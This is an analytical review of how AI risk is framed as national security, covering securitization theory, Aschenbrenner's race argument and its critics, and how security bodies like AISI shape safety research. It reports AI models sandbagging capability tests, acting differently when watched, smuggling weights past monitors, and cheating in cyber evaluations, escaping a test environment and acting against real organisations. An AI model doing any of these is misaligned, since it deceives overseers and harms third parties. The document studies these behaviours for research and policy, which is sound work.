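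Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that sovereign states assume the future has no fixed end. A warning that humanity may soon run out of time challenges this assumption, and with it the state system, so policymakers reinterpret the threat as something humanity can live with indefinitely. The paper's cases are the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. The climate case is hard for Sears to explain, because great-power rivalry was fading in those years. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not be enough for macrosecuritization to succeed. But they also say that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has failed, while Sears counted non-proliferation as a partial success, so scholars disagree even about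 the outcomes they are trying to explain.

Sears's study of AI ended before the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit of 2023, where China signed a declaration about catastrophic harm, so he could not know whether the declaration would lead to anything. His cases do support the more modest claim that when a technology could bring a large military advantage, rival powers have seldom given it up merely because someone warned that humanity was in danger. This suggests that warnings alone are unlikely to stop an AI race, whether or not national framings are to blame.

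### What American speakers try to protect

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both stories in American discussion of AI. They collected 25 speech acts (official documents, public statements and press articles) from the government, technical organisations and the media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

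"Security" was the most common of the reported codes, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" had only 383 uses and "adversary" 255. The combinations of codes are more informative than these individual counts.

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
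| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Passages about regulation often mention risk but almost never an adversary. Adversaries come up 18 times in passages about militarization, which never mention catastrophe. Catastrophe is mentioned most often alongside control. This would make sense if the speakers are worried about losing control of AI, but "control" could also refer to export controls.

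Within the government, they found a split between threat-based and risk-based language. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codes in President Biden's 2023 executive order and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which referred to China 696 times, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. They think institutions explain much of this split, because defence bodies talk about enemies and civilian departments about managing risk. They also considered politics, since most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. But they had too few documents to decide, and a 2020 order by Trump used mostly risk-based language.

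Technical organisations tended to focus on protecting humanity rather than the nation. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, scientists warned of catastrophic risks to humanity but asked mainly for research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this risk-based macrosecuritization. They classify the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 as threat-based because it lists AI alongside nuclear war. Some writers who rejected talk of extinction still described AI's lesser harms as risks to humanity.

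The study has several weaknesses. Its government documents came from a search for texts that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so a high count for "security" was almost guaranteed. Long reports dominate the raw totals, while the extinction statement, the most famous example of humanity-wide language, hardly affects them. The highest share for "militarization", 43.7%, comes from a Congressional Research Service briefing on military AI, which would use such words whether or not its author was alarmed. The article gives no measure of how far different coders would have agreed, and it covers only the United States, up to 2024. Above all, it examines what speakers said and not whether any audience accepted it, so it can identify securitizing moves but cannot show that securitization occurred.

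Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also discuss when the two kinds of securitization help or hinder each other, which is more useful for the dispute about Sears. A state that fears AI-designed biological weapons might protect itself by ordering developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make everyone safer. The same could happen even if the threat is a rival. If Washington makes AI companies protect their model weights from China, it also keeps the weights from terrorists. In other cases the two conflict, for example when states militarise the technology, spend more and more on a race, or consider attacking a rival's data centres before it gets too far ahead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the referent object matters less than how people describe the threat and which measures they choose. That seems right for individual measures, but countries that define each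 other as the threat will probably choose more measures that conflict with protecting humanity.

### Aschenbrenner's case for the nation

The best-known argument for treating superintelligence as a matter of national security is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner, who went on to found an AI investment firm, accepts much of what existential risk researchers believe. He expects machines far smarter than people within years and thinks controlling them will be hard, but he concludes that the United States must build them first.

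Leopold Aschenbrenner starts with military power. He argues that superintelligence would act like billions of tireless scientists and engineers, and might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might find and disable that country's submarines and missile launchers.

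In 2024 he thought the best Chinese models were no better than those of second-tier American companies. But he thought China could probably make enough of its own chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal any technology it could not invent itself.

Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory for more than patriotic reasons. A dictator with perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers would no longer have to worry about coups or revolts, and might rule for ever. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and therefore wants a system that can correct its mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would meet the definition of existential risk, so he can plausibly claim to be protecting humanity by protecting what he calls the free world.

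For AI safety, the most important step in the argument is about the size of the lead. If two countries are almost level, neither dares to pause when its tests look worrying. A country two years ahead could stop for six months, or move much of its computing power from improving its models to making them safe. Dafoe raised this possibility as a research question in 2018, and Aschenbrenner later turned it into a recommendation.

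He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Once both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, he argues, they will also see that being a few months behind could mean permanent defeat. Neither would trust the agreement, because the other could secretly resume work and win before it caught up. He wants the democracies to win first and then enforce rules on everyone else, as he says the United States did with nuclear weapons.

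In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence. He expects officials to ignore the issue and then move suddenly, as they did with Covid and the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for research, and more than two years passed before the full effort began. Aschenbrenner adds that start-ups cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world.

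Leopold Aschenbrenner says his main claim in *Situational Awareness* is a prediction, not a recommendation. But he also calls the government AGI project he predicts the only sane option, and the first two tenets of his "AGI Realism", in the chapter *V. Parting Thoughts*, are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been less accurate than his technical ones. According to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, looser export controls and commercial deals are not the security response he expected, and he is more reliable on computing and energy than on political coalitions. By December 2026, the AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House but had not merged into a national project. However, his deadline has not passed, and he expected the government to act late.

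### Futerman's reply

Soon after the essay appeared, Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the world he said he was describing, because a government project on this scale could only happen if people persuaded officials that the nation's survival depended on it. By Futerman's count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. It uses the word "existential" 7 times, three times about an existential race with China and only once clearly about the risk AI poses to humanity.

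Such counts are a crude measure, since Aschenbrenner can discuss the control of superhuman machines at length without using either word. His wording elsewhere supports Futerman better. When he asks whether AI companies will keep their promises on safety, he sees "the lives of every American" at stake. He also writes that, judging by history, the greatest existential risk from advanced AI is that people will use it to invent new means of mass killing, which shifts the danger from the machine to the people who have it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the essay as national and threat-based, but they thank Futerman for comments and rely on Sears as he does, so this is not independent confirmation.

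Futerman's more important objections are to Aschenbrenner's argument itself. If rivals know that superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent, they have a strong reason to attack before anyone finishes building it. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will understand what is at stake, but says little about what a frightened nuclear power would do in the meantime.

Futerman also doubts that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and in the 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. A government that has told itself for years that survival depends on speed may not notice when it is far enough ahead to slow down. Someone would first have to desecuritize the issue, which would be hard because the project would by then employ many people hired to win the race.

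He thinks restraint might be easier than Aschenbrenner supposes. Aschenbrenner briefly dismisses a pause, but he also expects the project to cost trillions of dollars. Only a handful of governments or companies could afford that, and they might welcome a reason not to spend it. The Baruch Plan failed partly because one side already had the weapon, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to surrender an advantage. That plan also took only about a year to draw up and negotiate, which suggests that another attempt would not take long.

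The reply won some praise and made one reader whom Aschenbrenner had persuaded less sure, but two others were not convinced. One thought Futerman had shown only that Aschenbrenner's conclusion was not inevitable, and still considered it more likely to be right. The other said the reply never really explained why humanity-wide securitization was feasible, and also pointed to domestic politics. In the summer of 2024 it looked as if Republicans might soon return to power, and JD Vance seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. This reader argued that security officials might be the only people who could persuade such a government to act, so researchers should talk to them even if a Manhattan Project was the probable result.

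This last point is the hardest for Futerman to answer, because securitization needs an audience with the power to act. He replied that one strategy's poor chance of success does not make another safe, and that Republicans care about other things besides national security. Later events give both sides some support. The second Trump administration did respond to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, but with an agreement that companies would police themselves. The June 2026 memorandum on national security still set the goal of an enduring advantage over all adversaries. Officials who accept a warning about AI may add it to their existing reasons for wanting to be ahead.

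Some military writing combines protecting the nation with protecting humanity. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a military journal, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would let the "Free World" win the AI race and also avert the existential risks that would remain after it won.

### The Manhattan Project and its critics

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following February. Two papers from early 2025 argued against such a project on national security grounds.

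"The Manhattan Trap" (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It then derives three dangers of a race: war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and, if the technology works as intended, so much power in a few hands that liberal democracy may not survive. It concludes that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

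The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a government scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The government races | 8 | 2 |

Here the best result for the government is that nobody races, because even the winner risks losing control. But if its rival is going to race, the government prefers to race too. With these scores, holding back is the better bet if the government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind is much worse, say −10 instead of 0, that likelihood has to be above about 86%. Inspections and other ways of checking on a rival matter because they can make the government more confident that the rival will hold back.

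If the government gives a lone victory 12 points instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The government does better by racing whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival no longer helps. Much of the dispute with Aschenbrenner is about this score. He thinks a country with a good lead can probably make superintelligence safe, so he values winning highly. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of the superintelligence will value winning much less. Securitization theory cannot settle this disagreement, because whether the winner can keep control is largely a technical question.

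The other paper was "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Schmidt chaired the commission that told the United States to win the competition over AI. Wang was then head of Scale AI, a data company with defence contracts. They argue that China would sabotage a US project to build an AI that could dominate it, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. A state could begin with spying and covert interference, move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

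Besides this deterrence, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and staying competitive, for instance by making more chips at home. States remain the main referent objects, but the standoff is also supposed to prevent a reckless project that could endanger everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely more on threats than Katzke and Futerman, who would use the same fears to reach an agreement.

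It is doubtful whether threats would work. A government can easily recognize a nuclear attack, but it would have to judge from outside how close a foreign company was to superintelligence, and then do enough damage to stop it without starting a war. A mistaken judgement could cause the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent. Agreements have a similar problem because they also depend on each side knowing what the other is doing.

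In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticizes the nuclear comparison. She observes that it has prevailed over dozens of other analogies and now appears throughout government statements and the press. People use it to argue for protecting either referent object, the nation or humanity. Those who want to win the AI race cite the Manhattan Project, while those who want international control cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency.

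Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful because it shows how much power a few individuals have. Only the American president can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few companies can release models that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm happens differently, though, because a released model does its damage later, through whoever misuses it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Aschenbrenner uses the same worry about company bosses to argue for a government project. Gibbons's example suggests that this would not necessarily spread power more widely, since the president has sole authority over nuclear weapons, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the many dangers of AI, and a race would make that difficult.

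All these proposals assume that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive in war. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, rejects both assumptions. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which looks much harder to defend after the advances of 2026. His argument about war does not depend entirely on that forecast. He says machines can observe and shoot, but people still have to decide what a war is for and what they will sacrifice to win it. The American defeat in Afghanistan shows that a huge technological lead does not guarantee victory in a limited war. Aschenbrenner could reply that he is talking about the power to disarm a rival completely, which the United States never tried to use in Afghanistan.

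Lindsay also argues that AI companies and defence contractors profit from stories of both paradise and apocalypse. He uses "securitization" to mean this kind of exaggeration. The Copenhagen School's meaning is broader, because people can also securitize a real threat. The profit motive is a good reason to check the companies' and contractors' claims carefully, but it does not show that the claims are false.

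### Three alternatives

Futerman would prefer to securitize AI on behalf of humanity, with the technology itself as the threat. The exceptional measure would be a moratorium or a single international project. He hopes that a shared danger could limit national rivalries, much as the Cold War limited many regional ones. He also expects less resistance than climate policy has met, because halting the most advanced AI would directly affect far fewer people and because several AI companies have publicly admitted that their products might cause extinction.

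Sears's record suggests that this is difficult, and success would bring the dangers Hobson and Corry saw in letting anyone act in humanity's name. Others worry that constant appeals to humanity's survival could weaken democratic institutions even if the catastrophe never comes. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, offers a less drastic version based on nuclear weapons. He argues that a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilisation, so great powers should repair their relations and seek "common security". This gives governments a national reason to care about humanity while still putting their own citizens first.

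Another proposal is to securitize only selected capabilities. A student of international relations argued for this in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and many Americans concluded that the United States had to move faster. The student thought they should have worried less about where the model came from and more about anyone releasing powerful models without restrictions. Governments could treat such releases, very rapid acceleration and the use of AI in weapons as security matters, and leave the rest of AI development alone.

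This is attractive because it would make the emergency smaller and give rivals something specific to negotiate about, but the student's precedent is weak. He suggests that distinguishing strategic from tactical nuclear weapons made the tactical ones easier to regulate, yet the main arms treaties between Washington and Moscow limited strategic weapons and mostly left tactical ones alone. AI capabilities are also harder to separate than warheads. A model that is good at finding software flaws is usually good at programming in general, so officials who start by controlling one dangerous ability may end up controlling much more.

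The remaining option is ordinary regulation of risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour risk-based measures in the near term and hope that AI will gradually become a subject of normal politics. Many of the AI safety field's own proposals, such as technical standards, tests and legal duties on developers, can be adopted without treating AI as an emergency. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think securitization would probably be needed before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain level of ability. They also concede that permanent risk management can make insecurity seem normal and encourage people to police themselves.

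Rita Floyd's work on the ethics of security offers a way to choose. *When is securitization morally required?* explains that, under her theory, securitization is permissible only if people can judge beforehand that it is the best option, after comparing its chances of success with those of less harmful alternatives, including ordinary politics and deliberate inaction. Aschenbrenner makes part of this comparison. He says that regulation might suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but that officials could not keep up if machines began to improve themselves within months. He gives much less attention to a moratorium, which would also be an emergency measure but would not require anyone to win a race. Supporters of ordinary regulation have to explain how it would work at that speed, or why AI will not improve so fast.

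## Has the security framing changed what safety researchers study?

The security framing has changed what governments test and how researchers describe the danger to officials, but its effect on published research as a whole is hard to find. Very few papers at the main AI conferences are about weapons or other dangerous abilities. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has grown at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) since ministers put "security" in its name.

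### Topics in published papers

No study seems to have tracked the field's topics with a single method from 2017 to 2026. Three studies cover parts of the period, and each defines AI safety differently.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019 in 11 areas, none of which concerned weapons or the use of AI for hacking. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but did not read all the papers. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Value alignment was small but growing quickly. Reward hacking, when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and interruptibility, or whether people can stop a system, are also close to existential risk but got little attention. Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting work was never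 published in a peer-reviewed outlet, so these subjects may have been more popular than the figures suggest. Still, they were a minor part of the formal literature well before security bodies became central to AI safety.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes the field just before governments became heavily involved, because its search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383 of 2,783 candidate papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that causes a model to make errors. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included systems that resist correction and a few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering. None of their eight types is about weapons or hostile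 states. However, they excluded papers that applied only to one narrow field, which may have removed work such as studies of AI and biological weapons. They also excluded most preprints and all forum posts, where existential risk researchers publish much of their work.

Only *Whose Safety?* covers the years after 2023. Its researchers used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. Their definition of safety explicitly includes misuse, CBRN weapons and loss of control, so they should have found security research if there was much of it. They counted 2,182 safety papers, including these:

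| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to judge) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
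| Control (keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |

A security agency would most obviously want research on dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk, and these topics account for 12 papers in six years. If national security had taken over academic AI safety, this number would surely be higher. But the count excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and companies and government institutes publish many of their dangerous-capability tests as reports or not at all. The count probably also misses much of the research on control and scheming for the same reason.

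Safety research has shifted toward attacking, constraining and testing models, but securitization may not be the reason. Papers in this group rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability and monitoring fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The 2020 share for the first group represents only about six of 34 papers. This group also includes alignment training, one of the field's oldest concerns, and *Whose Safety?* links the shift to the spread of chatbots. Interpretability and monitoring grew from 19 papers to about 417, or from 0.3% of all papers at these conferences to about 2%, and lost share only because safety research as a whole grew faster. Even the theory of idealised agents, which fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, went from six papers to about eight.

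These figures depend on definitions. *Mind the Gap!* earlier labelled 1,882 of the same papers as safety research, but *Whose Safety?* put only 27% of them in its safety class. It classed about 31% as work on making ordinary models reliable or explainable, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. A second language model also gave a different answer from the first in about 15% of the decisions about whether a paper was really about safety or ethics.

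### The British institute's agenda

The change is easier to see in government. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, three months after the institute changed its name, lists six areas of risk. Three of them start from people with bad intentions: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, and "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that people could use for good or harm. The other three are autonomous systems, AI's influence on what people think and feel, and society's resilience as AI spreads. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave deliberate misuse a single line. The difference is large, but a government institute and a group of machine-learning researchers would probably have chosen different subjects in any year.

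AISI lists threats to national security among its criteria for choosing what to study. It develops cyberattack scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and criminal misuse scenarios with the Home Office, the police and national security partners.

Security work has also influenced how AISI studies loss of control. The early agendas focused on how a machine could go wrong because of its designer's mistakes. AISI plans to study whether a model could secretly plant flaws in its developer's code, or break into the developer's computers and copy its own weights. It has also built a test of 50 tasks related to self-replication. In one task, a model tries to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job that another model monitors. This resembles research on disloyal employees, but the concern is still the field's original one, that AI could cause harm without any person intending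 it.

The titles and summaries of the posts on AISI's blog give a rough idea of how the balance has changed:

| Year | All posts | Cyberattack and defence, chemistry and biology, or crime | Misalignment, control or escape from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (from February) | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 33 | 3 | 7 |
| 2026 (to 26 October) | 41 | 12 | 11 |

Many of the remaining posts are about partnerships, software or testing methods, and someone else might sort a few borderline posts differently. Posts on both subjects increased, and those on loss of control increased faster in the year of the renaming. Posts on cyberattacks rose a year later, when AISI was testing models that could complete its simulated attacks from beginning to end. The number of posts is a poor measure of effort, though. AISI says it cannot publish its full methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and its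 agenda gives no details on dual-use science, so the public list probably understates the security half of the work.

No comparable count exists for the American centre, but one piece of its recent work fits national securitization well. In July 2026 it joined AISI in assessing the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and they found that it was behind the leading closed American models. Someone worried about loss of control would have less reason to care which country was ahead.

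Nobody seems to have measured how the topics of calls for proposals have changed, either. AISI's own calls covered several topics. It offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities in November 2024, announced 20 grants for safety across society in April 2025, and named 60 alignment projects in February 2026.

### From a threat to a test score

A security official who commissions a study usually has a decision to make, such as whether to ask a company to delay a model. The official needs to know what a certain kind of person could do with the model that they could not do without it. Evaluators call this difference "uplift". CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists what a test of it should specify, and in general terms the work goes like this:

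1. Officials and specialists write a threat model. They name a harmful outcome, the kind of person who might attempt it, what that person already has, and which steps usually stop them.
2. Specialists turn one or more of those steps into tasks. They use safe substitutes, because nobody can test a model by letting volunteers make a weapon.
3. The evaluators choose a threshold, such as the score of a human expert or a clear advantage over people who have only the internet.
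4. They report how far the model got, how much help it needed, and which obstacles remain between a good score and real harm.

The customer can shape the question at every step, especially through the choice of attacker. A model that explains laboratory technique well may greatly help a beginner but barely help a state weapons programme, so a test designed around beginners provides little evidence about the risk from states.

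People can also mistake a model's success at one task for a much broader ability, as CSET warned NIST in late 2024. CSIS gives an example from biology. In one study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did the practical work in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed all the stages. An official who saw only the first result might restrict a model that gave attackers little practical help.

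Other written tests have found large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with language models did better than beginners with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The tasks were computer-based, so they didn't test the practical obstacles. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. A government that wants a current answer has to keep commissioning harder questions, which gives researchers a reason to keep working on the subject.

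### DualChem

A government can choose what safety researchers study, as it did for the first benchmark from the partnership between CAISSI and Scale AI, which dates from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which areas related to national security it should start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale published the benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026.

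Experts selected DualChem's 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model can learn to refuse. DualChem uses realistic questions that a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions might ask. Scale keeps the data private so developers cannot train their models on the answers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another government testing project, from July, that also uses exclusive data.

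Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their assessments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered a question even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

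Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a beginner could get. The published scores measure only how well models do on their own. To measure uplift, researchers would also have to compare people who have a model with people who do not. FedScoop does not mention a score at which the government would act. Scale's head of policy says it is up to the government to analyse the results and decide what to do about them.

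CAISSI, the security customer, clearly influenced DualChem, since it chose the subject and will interpret the results. It is less clear that this diverted anyone from other research. Scale's business is testing, so without CAISSI it might have built a benchmark for another customer. The finding about refusals would also interest alignment researchers, because it shows that models' refusals do not balance harm against benefit in the way their developers presumably want.

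### What a study of a model's goals does differently

Evaluators testing a model's capabilities want its best performance, so they give it good tools, clear instructions and plenty of computing time. One success is often enough to show that the model can do something. Researchers studying a model's goals look instead for its worst behaviour, including behaviour it might hide, and no number of good results proves that it will always behave well. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

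A study of goals doesn't need an attacker either. Researchers give a model an ordinary job, perhaps one where it could succeed more easily by breaking its instructions, and observe what it does. They may change one detail at a time, such as whether the model has reason to think someone is watching. If it behaves well only under observation, that is a bad sign even if the task was harmless. DualChem would barely detect this kind of danger, because a model could be obedient or deceive its operators whatever its skill in chemistry.

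However, capability tests depend on the study of goals, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A government would then wrongly believe that the model could not help with a weapon. AISI's agenda treats sandbagging as a particular concern and describes several ways to detect it, including examining the model's written reasoning and looking for signs of deception in its internal workings. A security agency that wants reliable scores therefore has a reason to fund alignment and interpretability research, even if it is not worried about extinction.

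### Existential risk for security readers

Researchers who want officials to take AI seriously have often had to explain the danger in terms that officials already use. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) argues that "AI safety" helps with this because it is a boundary object, an idea vague enough for different communities to work on together without agreeing on what it means. A restriction on chip exports can then count as safety policy for one group and competition with China for another. Wang worries that tension with China might increase existential risk as well as reduce it, and that the shared term hides this trade-off.

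CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for national security professionals, is an early attempt at such a translation. It responded to a debate that CNAS thought was stuck between bias and extinction. The primer ranks crises by how well states can cope with them. Local authorities can handle an emergency, and regional authorities can handle a disaster. A catastrophe requires a state's highest level of response, and the state at first fails to manage it. An existential event could overwhelm every state and end civilisation or the human species.

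This scale makes large risks understandable to people who plan for crises, but it measures them by what governments can handle. Bostrom had defined existential risk in terms of the loss of humanity's future potential, which could happen without any visible crisis. CNAS advises security readers to concentrate on catastrophes because they are less speculative, are likely to become possible sooner, and often resemble dangers the government already prioritizes, such as biological attacks and nuclear escalation.

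*Catalyzing Crisis* still lists alignment and loss of control among the technical problems that could make a catastrophe worse, but it gives more prominence to China. The primer treats China as a rival and as an especially likely source of AI catastrophes, because its government is hurrying development, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents. The recommendations include better tests of what models can do and more resilience to disasters that start abroad. CNAS calls the risks "manageable" and warns against dwelling on the worst cases, so the framing is mostly risk-based, even though its first priority is protecting the United States.

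The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) keeps more of the original concern. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the federation in 1945. In this case, the field sought out security readers. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation from the existential risk community, paid for the report and the workshops behind it, which more than 300 people attended.

FAS starts with a standard formula from national security:

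Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or groups who might cause harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the resulting damage. The formula works well for a terrorist attack on a power station, because guards can reduce the station's vulnerability without changing the number of terrorists. Loss of control is harder to fit in because there may be no attacker at first. FAS says that the boundary between threat and vulnerability may blur. Weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that could allow the system itself to become a threat.

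Someone who treats threat and vulnerability as separate factors would underestimate how much oversight matters if poor oversight raises both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threat is 0.2, the vulnerability 0.4 and the consequence 1,000. Multiplied together, they give a risk of 80. If poor oversight doubles the vulnerability, the risk doubles to 160. If it also doubles the threat, because a badly supervised model is more likely to act against people, the risk rises to 320.

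*Converging Risks* also asks policymakers to state whether they think the relevant actor is a person, a person working with AI, or the AI system itself. It includes a possible loss of control with "potentially existential consequences" among the outcomes to plan for. Two possible reasons for the difference from *Catalyzing Crisis* are the funder and how much more capable models had become in the two years between the publications. Writers who use a security vocabulary can still include misaligned AI, although fitting it in takes some extra work.

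### Alignment research inside a security institute

AISI's hiring record is the best evidence that security work did not push out the older questions. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, AISI was hiring for three teams. One worked on safeguards against misuse, and the other two, on control and alignment, aimed to prevent developers from losing control of highly intelligent systems. By 2026 it was recruiting for a three-part red team. According to the job advertisement *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, the alignment part focuses on loss of control, including deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

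These teams have published regularly. In April 2025 the institute released a paper on how to evaluate control measures, and in October it released a software library for control experiments. A month later it reported on tests for misalignment in three of Anthropic's Claude models, including one that had not yet been released. In 2026 it examined whether models would sabotage safety research, and ran attacks against the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own models. The institute also presented ten papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, on subjects from misuse safeguards to loss of control (AISI, 2025).

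Funding also shows that alignment research has not disappeared. The Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI runs with partners, had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects. A UK government factsheet mentions the programme alongside AISI's work with the cyber security centre and defence science agencies. Without spending or staffing figures for each team, it is impossible to say whether alignment's share of the institute has risen or fallen.

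The people in charge do not seem to see the two kinds of work as competing. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was previously a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that under him, some staff tested models on a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, while others studied whether models notice they are being tested and change their behaviour.

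Some of the most important recent evidence about misaligned AI has come from security tests meant to measure what models could do for an attacker. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, and in October it published an investigation of the alignment failures behind this. The same summer, OpenAI revealed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to, partly to find information that would help them cheat.

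Even so, AISI says in a job notice for a new team on the risks of AI agents that models of how loss of control might happen are "far less developed" than those for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. The gap could reflect where security agencies put their effort, but researchers also have many more cases to learn from, because people have carried out cyberattacks and made chemical weapons for decades. The new team will draw on expertise that exists only inside government, especially in the national security community. If it succeeds, loss-of-control researchers will have detailed scenarios like those in cyber security, written with help from security officials.

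## Who pays for the research, and does the money steer it?

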